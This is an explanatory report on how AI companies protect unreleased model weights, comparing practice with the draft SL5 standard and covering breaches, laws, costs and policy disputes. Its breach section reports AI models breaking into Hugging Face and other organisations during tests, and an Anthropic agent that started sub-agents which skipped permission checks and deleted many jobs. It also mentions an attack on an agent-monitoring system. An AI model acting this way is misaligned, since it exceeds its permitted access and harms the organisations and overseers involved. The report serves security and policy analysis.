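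Little is publicly known about how Chinese AI companies guard unreleased weights. Seventeen Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024 that mention data and infrastructure security but set no standard comparable to a RAND level. In 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports to prevent leaks. US employers could not lawfully do this, and it does not protect weights from hackers.

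### What outsiders have checked

Almost everything known about these controls comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic says that outside auditors reviewed the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. The company also holds security certifications such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Auditors for these certifications examine how a company manages security and whether it follows its own procedures, but they don't mount an attack with the resources of a state.

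Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have focused on subjects other than weight security. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research, not its appendix on weights. According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but didn't.

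From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting on another Anthropic system kept the filters that block dangerous biology questions off for all traffic from the contractors who rate the company's models' answers. It also turned off the record of what the filters would have caught. This didn't involve weight security, but a faulty output limit or access rule could go unnoticed for just as long, so outside tests are useful.

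Anthropic has begun giving embedded evaluators from outside the company access similar to an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation requiring such evaluators at every frontier developer. They could read the redacted caveats and compare them with the real systems without publishing details that would help attackers. To judge weight security well, they would need experience with state-level hacking. Each evaluator would also be another person with inside access whom a state might recruit.

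### Breaches in 2025 and 2026

AI companies had many security failures in these two years, but there is no public confirmation that anyone stole a closed frontier model's weights.

| Date | Company | What happened | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | An open database exposed chats and secret keys | No theft reported |
| Early 2025 | xAI | An employee posted a key to unreleased models on a public site | No theft reported |
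| November 2025 | OpenAI | An intruder took customers' names and email addresses from a supplier, Mixpanel | No theft reported |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | The company exposed draft documents and, separately, the source code of a product | No theft reported |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Contractors used an unreleased model without permission | None taken, according to Anthropic |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI's models broke into its data-processing systems | No theft of closed weights reported |

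The April case came closest to a frontier model. A few contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw in a vendor's system to get an API key, a password that lets a program send requests to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

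The contractors could query the model, as a customer could, but not copy its weights. The case supports RAND's advice to give people restricted interfaces instead of the weights themselves. It also shows how a supplier's weak security can expose a model that the developer considers too dangerous for general release. The xAI key reported by the journalist Brian Krebs caused the same kind of exposure for about two months.

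Anthropic's March leaks were simple mistakes. *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns* (Curry, 2026) describes documents in which Anthropic discussed the dangers of its unannounced Mythos model. The company had left them in publicly accessible cloud storage, according to a Fortune report cited in VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic's Reported 'Mythos' Leak Exposed an Unreleased Model*. Days later, it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. A rule that keeps weights out of unapproved storage guards against leaving a model file publicly accessible in the same way as the documents, provided the rule covers every storage account.

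The intruder in the case of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers, was an AI model from OpenAI. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that it used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers.

Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also broke into other organisations during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three of its cases to a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment, which gave the models internet access. Staff found the break-ins only when they reviewed about 141,000 test runs. A model can work in such an environment without its weights being stored there, and nobody has reported that any weights leaked. But the testers thought the environment was isolated, and an SL5 site would depend on its isolation holding for years.

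One internal failure at Anthropic involved what the August report called very sensitive resources. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster, and old instructions caused it to start other agents that skipped the normal permission checks. One of these deleted a large number of jobs. Monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents, so the company discovered the problem from the damage, which an agent quietly copying data would not have caused. Anthropic now has controls that would probably block the same sequence, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all activity on sensitive clusters.

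### Current practice compared with SL5

The table compares the draft SL5 standard with the most advanced measures that companies or credible reports describe. The middle column combines measures from several companies, so no single company necessarily has them all.

| SL5 requirement | Best documented practice | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Isolation:** no connection to outside networks; weights and systems that read them in one building | Restricted clusters at Anthropic; offline systems for much of OpenAI's technology | Whether the strongest models' weights are on a fully isolated network |
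| **Output cap:** a physical limit on data leaving the enclave | Network limits at Anthropic | The permitted rate, and whether one limit covers all copies |
| **Accelerators:** weights hidden from the host and protected from tampering | Chips with partial protection are on sale; Anthropic has helped publish a design for using them | Whether any developer runs its strongest models this way |
| **Small software base:** only tested, signed and approved programs | Approved programs on Anthropic's staff devices; reviewed programs on Google's servers | How much code can read the weights |
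| **Building:** rooms like those for secret intelligence, with shielded racks | Fingerprint locks on some OpenAI rooms; layered security at Anthropic's offices | Shielding and tamper checks in the data centres |
| **Vetting:** five tiers of staff, with two people for sensitive acts | Two-person approval at Anthropic and OpenAI; OpenAI's project tents | How deeply companies vet staff, and how many can copy the weights |

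The two-person approval comes closest to what the draft requires. A company can adopt it by changing its software and working habits, without new chips or buildings. The largest visible gap between current practice and the draft is in accelerators, because no supplier sells a chip that meets all of its requirements.

A company with an entry in the last column may still be protected, since it may have good reasons not to tell attackers how strong its defenses are or how many people have access. But a company that had built an isolated, shielded site for its strongest model could say so without revealing the details, and none has said so.

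Some models already run on much more isolated networks. Anthropic's February report describes Claude Gov, a version for national security work that runs on Amazon's clouds for classified US government data. Users need at least a Secret clearance and must work from approved networks. The strongest Claude Gov model at the time was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't Anthropic's best model, and ordinary copies of Sonnet 4.5 remained on commercial servers. A thief would target the copies that are easier to steal, so the government network protects its users' secrets better than it protects Anthropic's weights.

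### What laws and commitments require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers. The law doesn't specify which attackers the security must stop, so a company can comply by accurately describing SL2 measures and carrying them out. It can also redact details to protect its security. Each violation of the framework carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

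SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to California, normally within 15 days. Theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign state copied a model and used it quietly, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under that provision, so other companies might not learn that they faced the same attacker.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text follows California's approach in requiring companies to publish frameworks, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. It doesn't set a RAND level either.

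The EU's AI Act goes somewhat further, requiring "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. Companies can show that they comply by following its code of practice, under which each developer states which attackers it intends to stop. The list must include insiders, outside non-state attackers and any others the company expects. The code also calls for measures such as encrypting the weights and keeping a register of every place they are stored.

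A developer that expects attacks by states should therefore plan for them. But each developer judges for itself which attacks to expect, and the code doesn't require SL4 or SL5. Its reporting rule is stricter than California's, because developers must report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days of discovering it, even if nobody has been hurt. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still applies to it.

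Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a broader duty for US developers. They would have to protect the whole development environment from outsiders and insiders, test their own defences regularly, and publish an outline of their security. A government agency could ask for the details, so at least one outside body could see the caveats that companies now redact. The agency would need skilled staff and good security of its own, because its files would describe the weaknesses of every frontier developer.

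The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors can only measure a company against the standard they are given, so the accord will do little against foreign intelligence services unless the January standards specify which attackers the controls must stop.

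## The cost of SL5 and the dispute over whether to build it

No law requires an AI company to reach SL5, so a company will try only if it thinks the protection is worth the money and the lost time. The cost is hard to estimate because no company has announced a working SL5 site. Specialists disagree about whether the measures would work, and about how much a state would gain from stolen weights when it can get similar abilities in other ways.

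### How soon SL5 could exist

When RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 wasn't yet possible, the obstacle was mainly engineering. RAND had left out measures that needed novel research or might prove infeasible, and it expected some of the remaining work to take years. It advised companies that need to reach several security levels quickly to start on the slowest measures of the higher levels while still working on the lower ones.

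RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is more optimistic about a narrower task. It describes an SL5 building that runs finished models but doesn't train them. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, uses data diodes (devices that let data through in one direction only), and applies formal methods to the components that need the most assurance. The paper says such a site can be built now with proven technology. Users would have to accept fixed software, few connections and very restricted entry, so it recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The claim to reach SL5 still rests on a plan, because detailed design and prototyping are the next step.

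The SL5 Task Force wants companies to have the option of switching to SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its figures for how quickly a company should then be able to switch vary: one to three months in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lisa Thiergart*, three to six months in the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, and six months in the March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues. The institute, which housed the Task Force, thought that by default AI would probably automate AI research before anyone reached SL5. Thiergart said in May 2025 that the work was probably about three years late.

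The SL5 Task Force is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier AI companies, according to *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile from MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers. The MATS advert for a place on the team, *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, lists physical tests of the components and measurements of how productive researchers are behind an air gap. The productivity figures would be especially useful because there is little data behind the current debate over how much an air gap slows research.

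Even six months is realistic only if all the slow work is already done. Chips probably take longest. NVIDIA needed about four years to add confidential computing to a GPU, and an AI company can't influence a chip once the manufacturer has settled the design. Construction also takes years, though existing secure buildings may save some of that time. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies will run a commercial AI cloud inside data centres accredited as SCIFs. This is a partial precedent, since SCIF accreditation doesn't supply the protected accelerators or the 100 dB racks that the SL5 draft requires.

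A company can vet its custodians during construction. A standard government background check can take months or even years, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), and Thiergart considers the US clearance process too slow for the AI industry. If the company waits until the building is finished to choose its custodians, the building could be empty for a year or more.

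### A national sprint

Nevo argued in 2025 that companies won't do this work on their own, for two reasons. First, a company bears only part of the harm if someone compromises its model. If a foreign state plants a backdoor to use in a future war, for example, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Second, a company that spends heavily on security will fall behind rivals that don't.

Nevo therefore proposed a national programme lasting two to three years, coordinated by the White House's National Security Council and its science office. Government agencies would do most of the development:

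| Area | Main tasks | Proposed leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Audit the code AI companies rely on, replace insecure parts, and make formal verification usable by non-specialists | NSA, DARPA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency |
| Hardware | Share government anti-tamper technology, fund secure chips, and trace where components come from | DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department |
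| Staff | Design faster screening and advise on access controls | CISA, with the defence agency that runs background checks |
| Buildings | Study, test and then build secure data centres | The Defense or Energy Department |
| Operations | Attack important AI systems every quarter as a test, and share intelligence about threats | NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA |

AI companies would supply the models and advise on the designs. They could adopt the tools voluntarily, or the government could later pay or require them to. Nevo's main argument for creating this option is that it doesn't in itself slow AI development, because nobody has to use the strictest measures until a model is important enough.

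The buildings would come in three stages. Agencies would first study whether a highly secure AI data centre is feasible and whether they could convert existing sites. They would then fund small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. These could handle sensitive government work, and could take in a model at short notice if its developer discovered after training that securing it was critical. Full-scale sites would follow, which the government would own and run with private partners, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories.

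The results so far are mostly standards and designs. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for standards for high-security AI data centres, and Guo and Tomlinson wrote their draft in response. The draft is voluntary, though Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* points out that NIST's guidance often ends up in government contracts. A NIST workshop agenda (2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3, so officials have at least heard the proposals.

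RAND's August design is the closest match to the pilot stage, but RAND started the project itself and funded it with donations and its own income. In December 2026, two former White House officials were still asking the government to do more. Brianna Rosen wanted the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise, and Anne Neuberger said companies should "be required to do a lot more", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

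Other specialists also think the government has to be involved. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts to rank possible projects for *AI Security Priorities*. The experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first for importance, confidential computing fourth, joint public and private investment sixth, and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. None of these four was among the top six for cost-effectiveness, where a shared library of security guidance came first. The experts may think SL5's hardware is important but cheaper work should come before it.

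Deterrence would threaten a thief with consequences instead of keeping him out, as SL5 is meant to do. It is cheaper than shielded buildings, but the victim has to notice the theft and show who did it. Nevo is also a senior author on the ranking, so its support for government investment isn't fully independent of the sprint proposal. Several of his coauthors work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits, and they disclosed that the company could profit from some of the recommendations.

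### What SL5 would cost

The only public figure for full-scale SL5 sites is Nevo's "tens of billions", given without a breakdown. It isn't clear whether this includes the accelerators, which a company would have to buy for an ordinary data centre anyway. The sum is large but in proportion to the industry's spending. For example, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to pay Oracle $30 billion a year for 4.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, according to Capacity Media's *OpenAI tightens security after DeepSeek copy claims*.

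The cost of delay is easier to estimate. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a 100-megawatt US data centre a year late costs more than $500 million over the site's lifetime, or over 5% of its value. If the cost grows in proportion to size, a year's delay to a 300-megawatt campus would cost more than $1.5 billion. The estimate is for ordinary data centres, where delays come from permits and grid connections, but time spent on shielding and inspection would also leave the machines idle.

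Research and development add to the cost. A summary of the forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* says SL5 needs up to five years of work and "massive investment", again without a breakdown. Running costs are even less certain. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that ordinary monitoring tools may not cope with the amount of data AI systems move, and that companies will hesitate to shut down a suspicious machine because idle accelerators are expensive.

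### Would it stop a state?

Some security practitioners think that no organisation can protect a file it uses every day from a leading state for years, whatever it spends. They also doubt that a company would apply the SL5 measures in full. In their experience, managers ask for the highest level of protection, reject the isolation it requires, and settle for something weaker under the same name. Some of the people RAND interviewed took a similar view of OC5 attackers.

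A target makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose a company wants an 80% chance of keeping a model for two years. If the risk is the same each year, then

(1 − *q*)² = 0.8

where *q* is the chance of theft in one year, so *q* can be at most about 10.6%. At that rate, the chance of keeping the model for five years is only 57%. A sceptic would say that no real system gets *q* anywhere near 10% against an OC5 operation. Supporters can answer that two years may be enough in a race between countries, though this is little help if the main worry is misuse.

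Thiergart makes a more modest claim, that companies can at least make attacks much more expensive. Even the leading states can run only a few OC5 operations at a time, so making each one more expensive would protect some targets. But SL4 also makes attacks more expensive, and it is meant to stop most of a leading state's ordinary operations. The case for also paying for SL5 depends on it stopping attackers who could get past SL4, and the sceptics deny that it would.

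In Nevo's quarterly test attacks, testers would use zero-days, physical intrusion and employees' login details against a real site. If they got in every time, the sceptics would have a strong case. Failure would be weaker evidence that the site was secure, because a real OC5 operation could spend years and $1 billion on the same target.

### What a state could get without the weights

Another objection is that a state doesn't need to steal the weights, because it can distil a model that is sold to the public. AI Frontiers notes that researchers once extracted part of an OpenAI model by sending it queries. This weakens the case for protecting public models at SL5. It matters much less for the internal model that the SL5 draft is designed for, because outsiders can't query it.

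Stolen ideas are a more serious problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that obtained methods 16 months ahead of its own could train an equally good model with a quarter of the computing power. It would still need chips, data and time to train the model, whereas a thief with the weights could start using the model almost immediately.

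The RAND team listed 44 ways to steal ideas and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, to match the five attacker classes. The main defence is compartmentalisation, giving each person and machine only part of the information. ISL1 and ISL2 are ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds separated networks, formal rules for classifying data and a programme to detect insider threats. At ISL4 and ISL5, researchers might have to work in shielded rooms and accept limits on their travel and conversations.

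Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the rules for protecting ideas to hurt productivity more than the matching rules for weights, because ideas are part of nearly everything a researcher does. They allow a company to choose a different level for each, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its ideas. Protecting ideas without protecting weights makes less sense, since someone with a model's weights can work out some of the methods behind it.

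Open-weight models may limit the benefit of securing closed ones, because anyone can download them. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* described a Chinese open-weight model that its developer placed only slightly behind the best American models. The best open-weight models are still only a few months behind the best closed models on sale. If a closed model has a dangerous ability that will be freely available in a few months, even perfect security delays the spread of that ability only by those months.

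This is a good argument against SL5 for most models that companies already sell. It is weaker for unreleased models, which may be further ahead. A gap of a few months could also matter much more once AI speeds up AI research. Thiergart adds that security matters even if China catches up completely. Two equal rivals would each have a strong reason to sabotage the other, and open weights don't reduce that risk. A company that lost weeks of automated research to sabotage might never recover its position.

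### The cost in speed

Rosen said that air gaps, tighter control of suppliers and restricted access would reduce a company's competitiveness and have an economic cost, according to World Journal. Isolation could also hurt recruitment. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Thiergart agrees that engineers won't move to the desert, and says the extreme compartmentalisation common in government would reduce productivity too much.

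Nevo replied that most work in an AI company doesn't require direct access to the full weights of a frontier model, so SL5 would affect only small groups. This holds for Nevo's version of SL5 but less so for the SL5 draft, which also protects research and requires every office connected to the SL5 Network to be in a Red Zone. A company that wants to limit the disruption would have to protect only its weights at SL5 and accept weaker protection for its research.

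A simple calculation shows how much slowdown might be worth accepting. Suppose SL5 slows research by a fraction *s* for *T* months, a theft would wipe out a lead of *L* months, and SL5 lowers the chance of theft by *d*. Counting only the company's lead, SL5 is worth it if

*s* × *T* < *d* × *L*

With a lead of three months and a 50-point reduction in the chance of theft over a year, the right-hand side is 1.5 months, so a company could accept a slowdown of up to 12.5%. With a lead of a year, it could accept up to 50%. These figures are illustrative and leave out misuse and sabotage, which would justify a larger slowdown. Anthropic has already accepted a delay of about 1.5 months by postponing its next training run for at least six weeks, partly for security.

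A company that slows down alone to improve its security loses ground to competitors that don't. A rule covering every domestic company would leave their order unchanged, but it wouldn't slow foreign developers. Thiergart suggested rewarding companies that reach SL4 or SL5, for example with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. Faster construction could make up for some of the time that security takes.

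### Secrecy and concentrated power

Under the SL5 draft, a small group would control an internal model that nobody outside could use or examine. Outsiders couldn't find its faults by using it, as they often do with public models. If the model automates AI research, the people who control it could gain a large advantage before the public knew what it could do.

Government ownership of the buildings would add to this concern, because SL5 would do little to stop an administration from taking over a model on a site the government owned. The summary of the forum post on weight security says that government involvement is probably necessary but carries its own risks.

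Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, would treat the riskiest models and the methods for building them as state secrets. His support for secrecy is notable because he has written extensively about the harm that excessive government secrecy does. He draws a comparison with nuclear sites, where publishing information can't stop a foreign intelligence service. But making the methods secret would go well beyond protecting the weights, and would make it harder for independent scientists to check a company's claims.

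A company can keep its weights secret and still publish how the model behaves, and it can let evaluators run tests inside the secure site through an interface that doesn't release the weights. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But under the SL5 draft's private vetting, the company would decide whom to clear and could keep out an evaluator it disliked. For scrutiny to work, evaluators would therefore need a legal right of entry, and someone other than the company would have to vet them.

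### SL4 for public models and SL5 for internal ones

One compromise is to use SL5 only for the strongest internal models and SL4 for commercial models. This fits the evidence on distillation and open weights, because it spends the most on protecting models that a rival can't get another way. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* also argues for government help in securing unreleased models.

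SL4 would still be difficult for a popular service, because RAND's suggested cap on outgoing data would block nearly all of its answers. The company would have to rely on something less proven, such as spot checks on the answers.

Protection would also drop from SL5 to SL4 when the company released an internal model. A state that failed to steal the model from the SL5 site could wait and attack the SL4 copies. If the company releases each model six months after training, SL5 protects the weights for only six months. This may be enough to preserve a lead in research, but it does little to prevent misuse. A company worried about misuse would have to keep the model internal permanently, or serve it only to a few users from a site like the one RAND designed in August.

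### Waiting for a capability threshold

The other compromise is to raise security only when a model becomes dangerous enough. Arnold proposes three tiers of risk, with thresholds based on abilities such as strategic planning and acting independently. Low-risk models would stay unregulated, while those in the highest tier would need government-audited data centres and staff with security clearances. Nevo would similarly wait to use SL5 until models are dangerous enough, but wants the tools ready beforehand.

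This avoids spending billions on models that don't need it. But it works only if the company can raise its security about as fast as its models improve. The table assumes that a company needs SL5 by the end of 2028, the year by which OpenAI expects to have automated researchers.

| Work | Estimated time | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| All research and development for SL5, by the forum post's estimate | Five years | End of 2023 |
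| A new security feature in an AI chip, judging by NVIDIA's experience | Four years | End of 2024 |
| Nevo's national sprint | Two to three years | End of 2025 to end of 2026 |
| The final switch, if everything else is ready | Six months | Mid-2028 |

These estimates are rough and overlap, and the sprint aims to shorten some of them, but only the work in the last row could wait until a model crosses a threshold. A company that began chip design, construction and vetting at that point would have to leave the model poorly protected for years or stop using it for that long. Commercial pressure would make it very hard to keep the model out of use.

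A company could set an earlier threshold as a warning, but it would have to predict its models' abilities about four years ahead to allow time for new chips. It is more practical to start the slow work now and use the threshold only to decide when to switch. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the same advice for protecting ideas, saying that any company that may eventually need the top security levels should plan its buildings, vetting and supply chain now. Starting early gives up part of the saving, because the company pays for preparations it may never use.

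Nevo's pilot sites would reduce that expense. A small site that only runs models costs less than a full training campus and could house a model that turned out to be more capable than expected. However, the site would protect the model's weights only after they arrived. A company has to at least partly train a model before it can measure the model's abilities, and a spy may have copied the weights by then.
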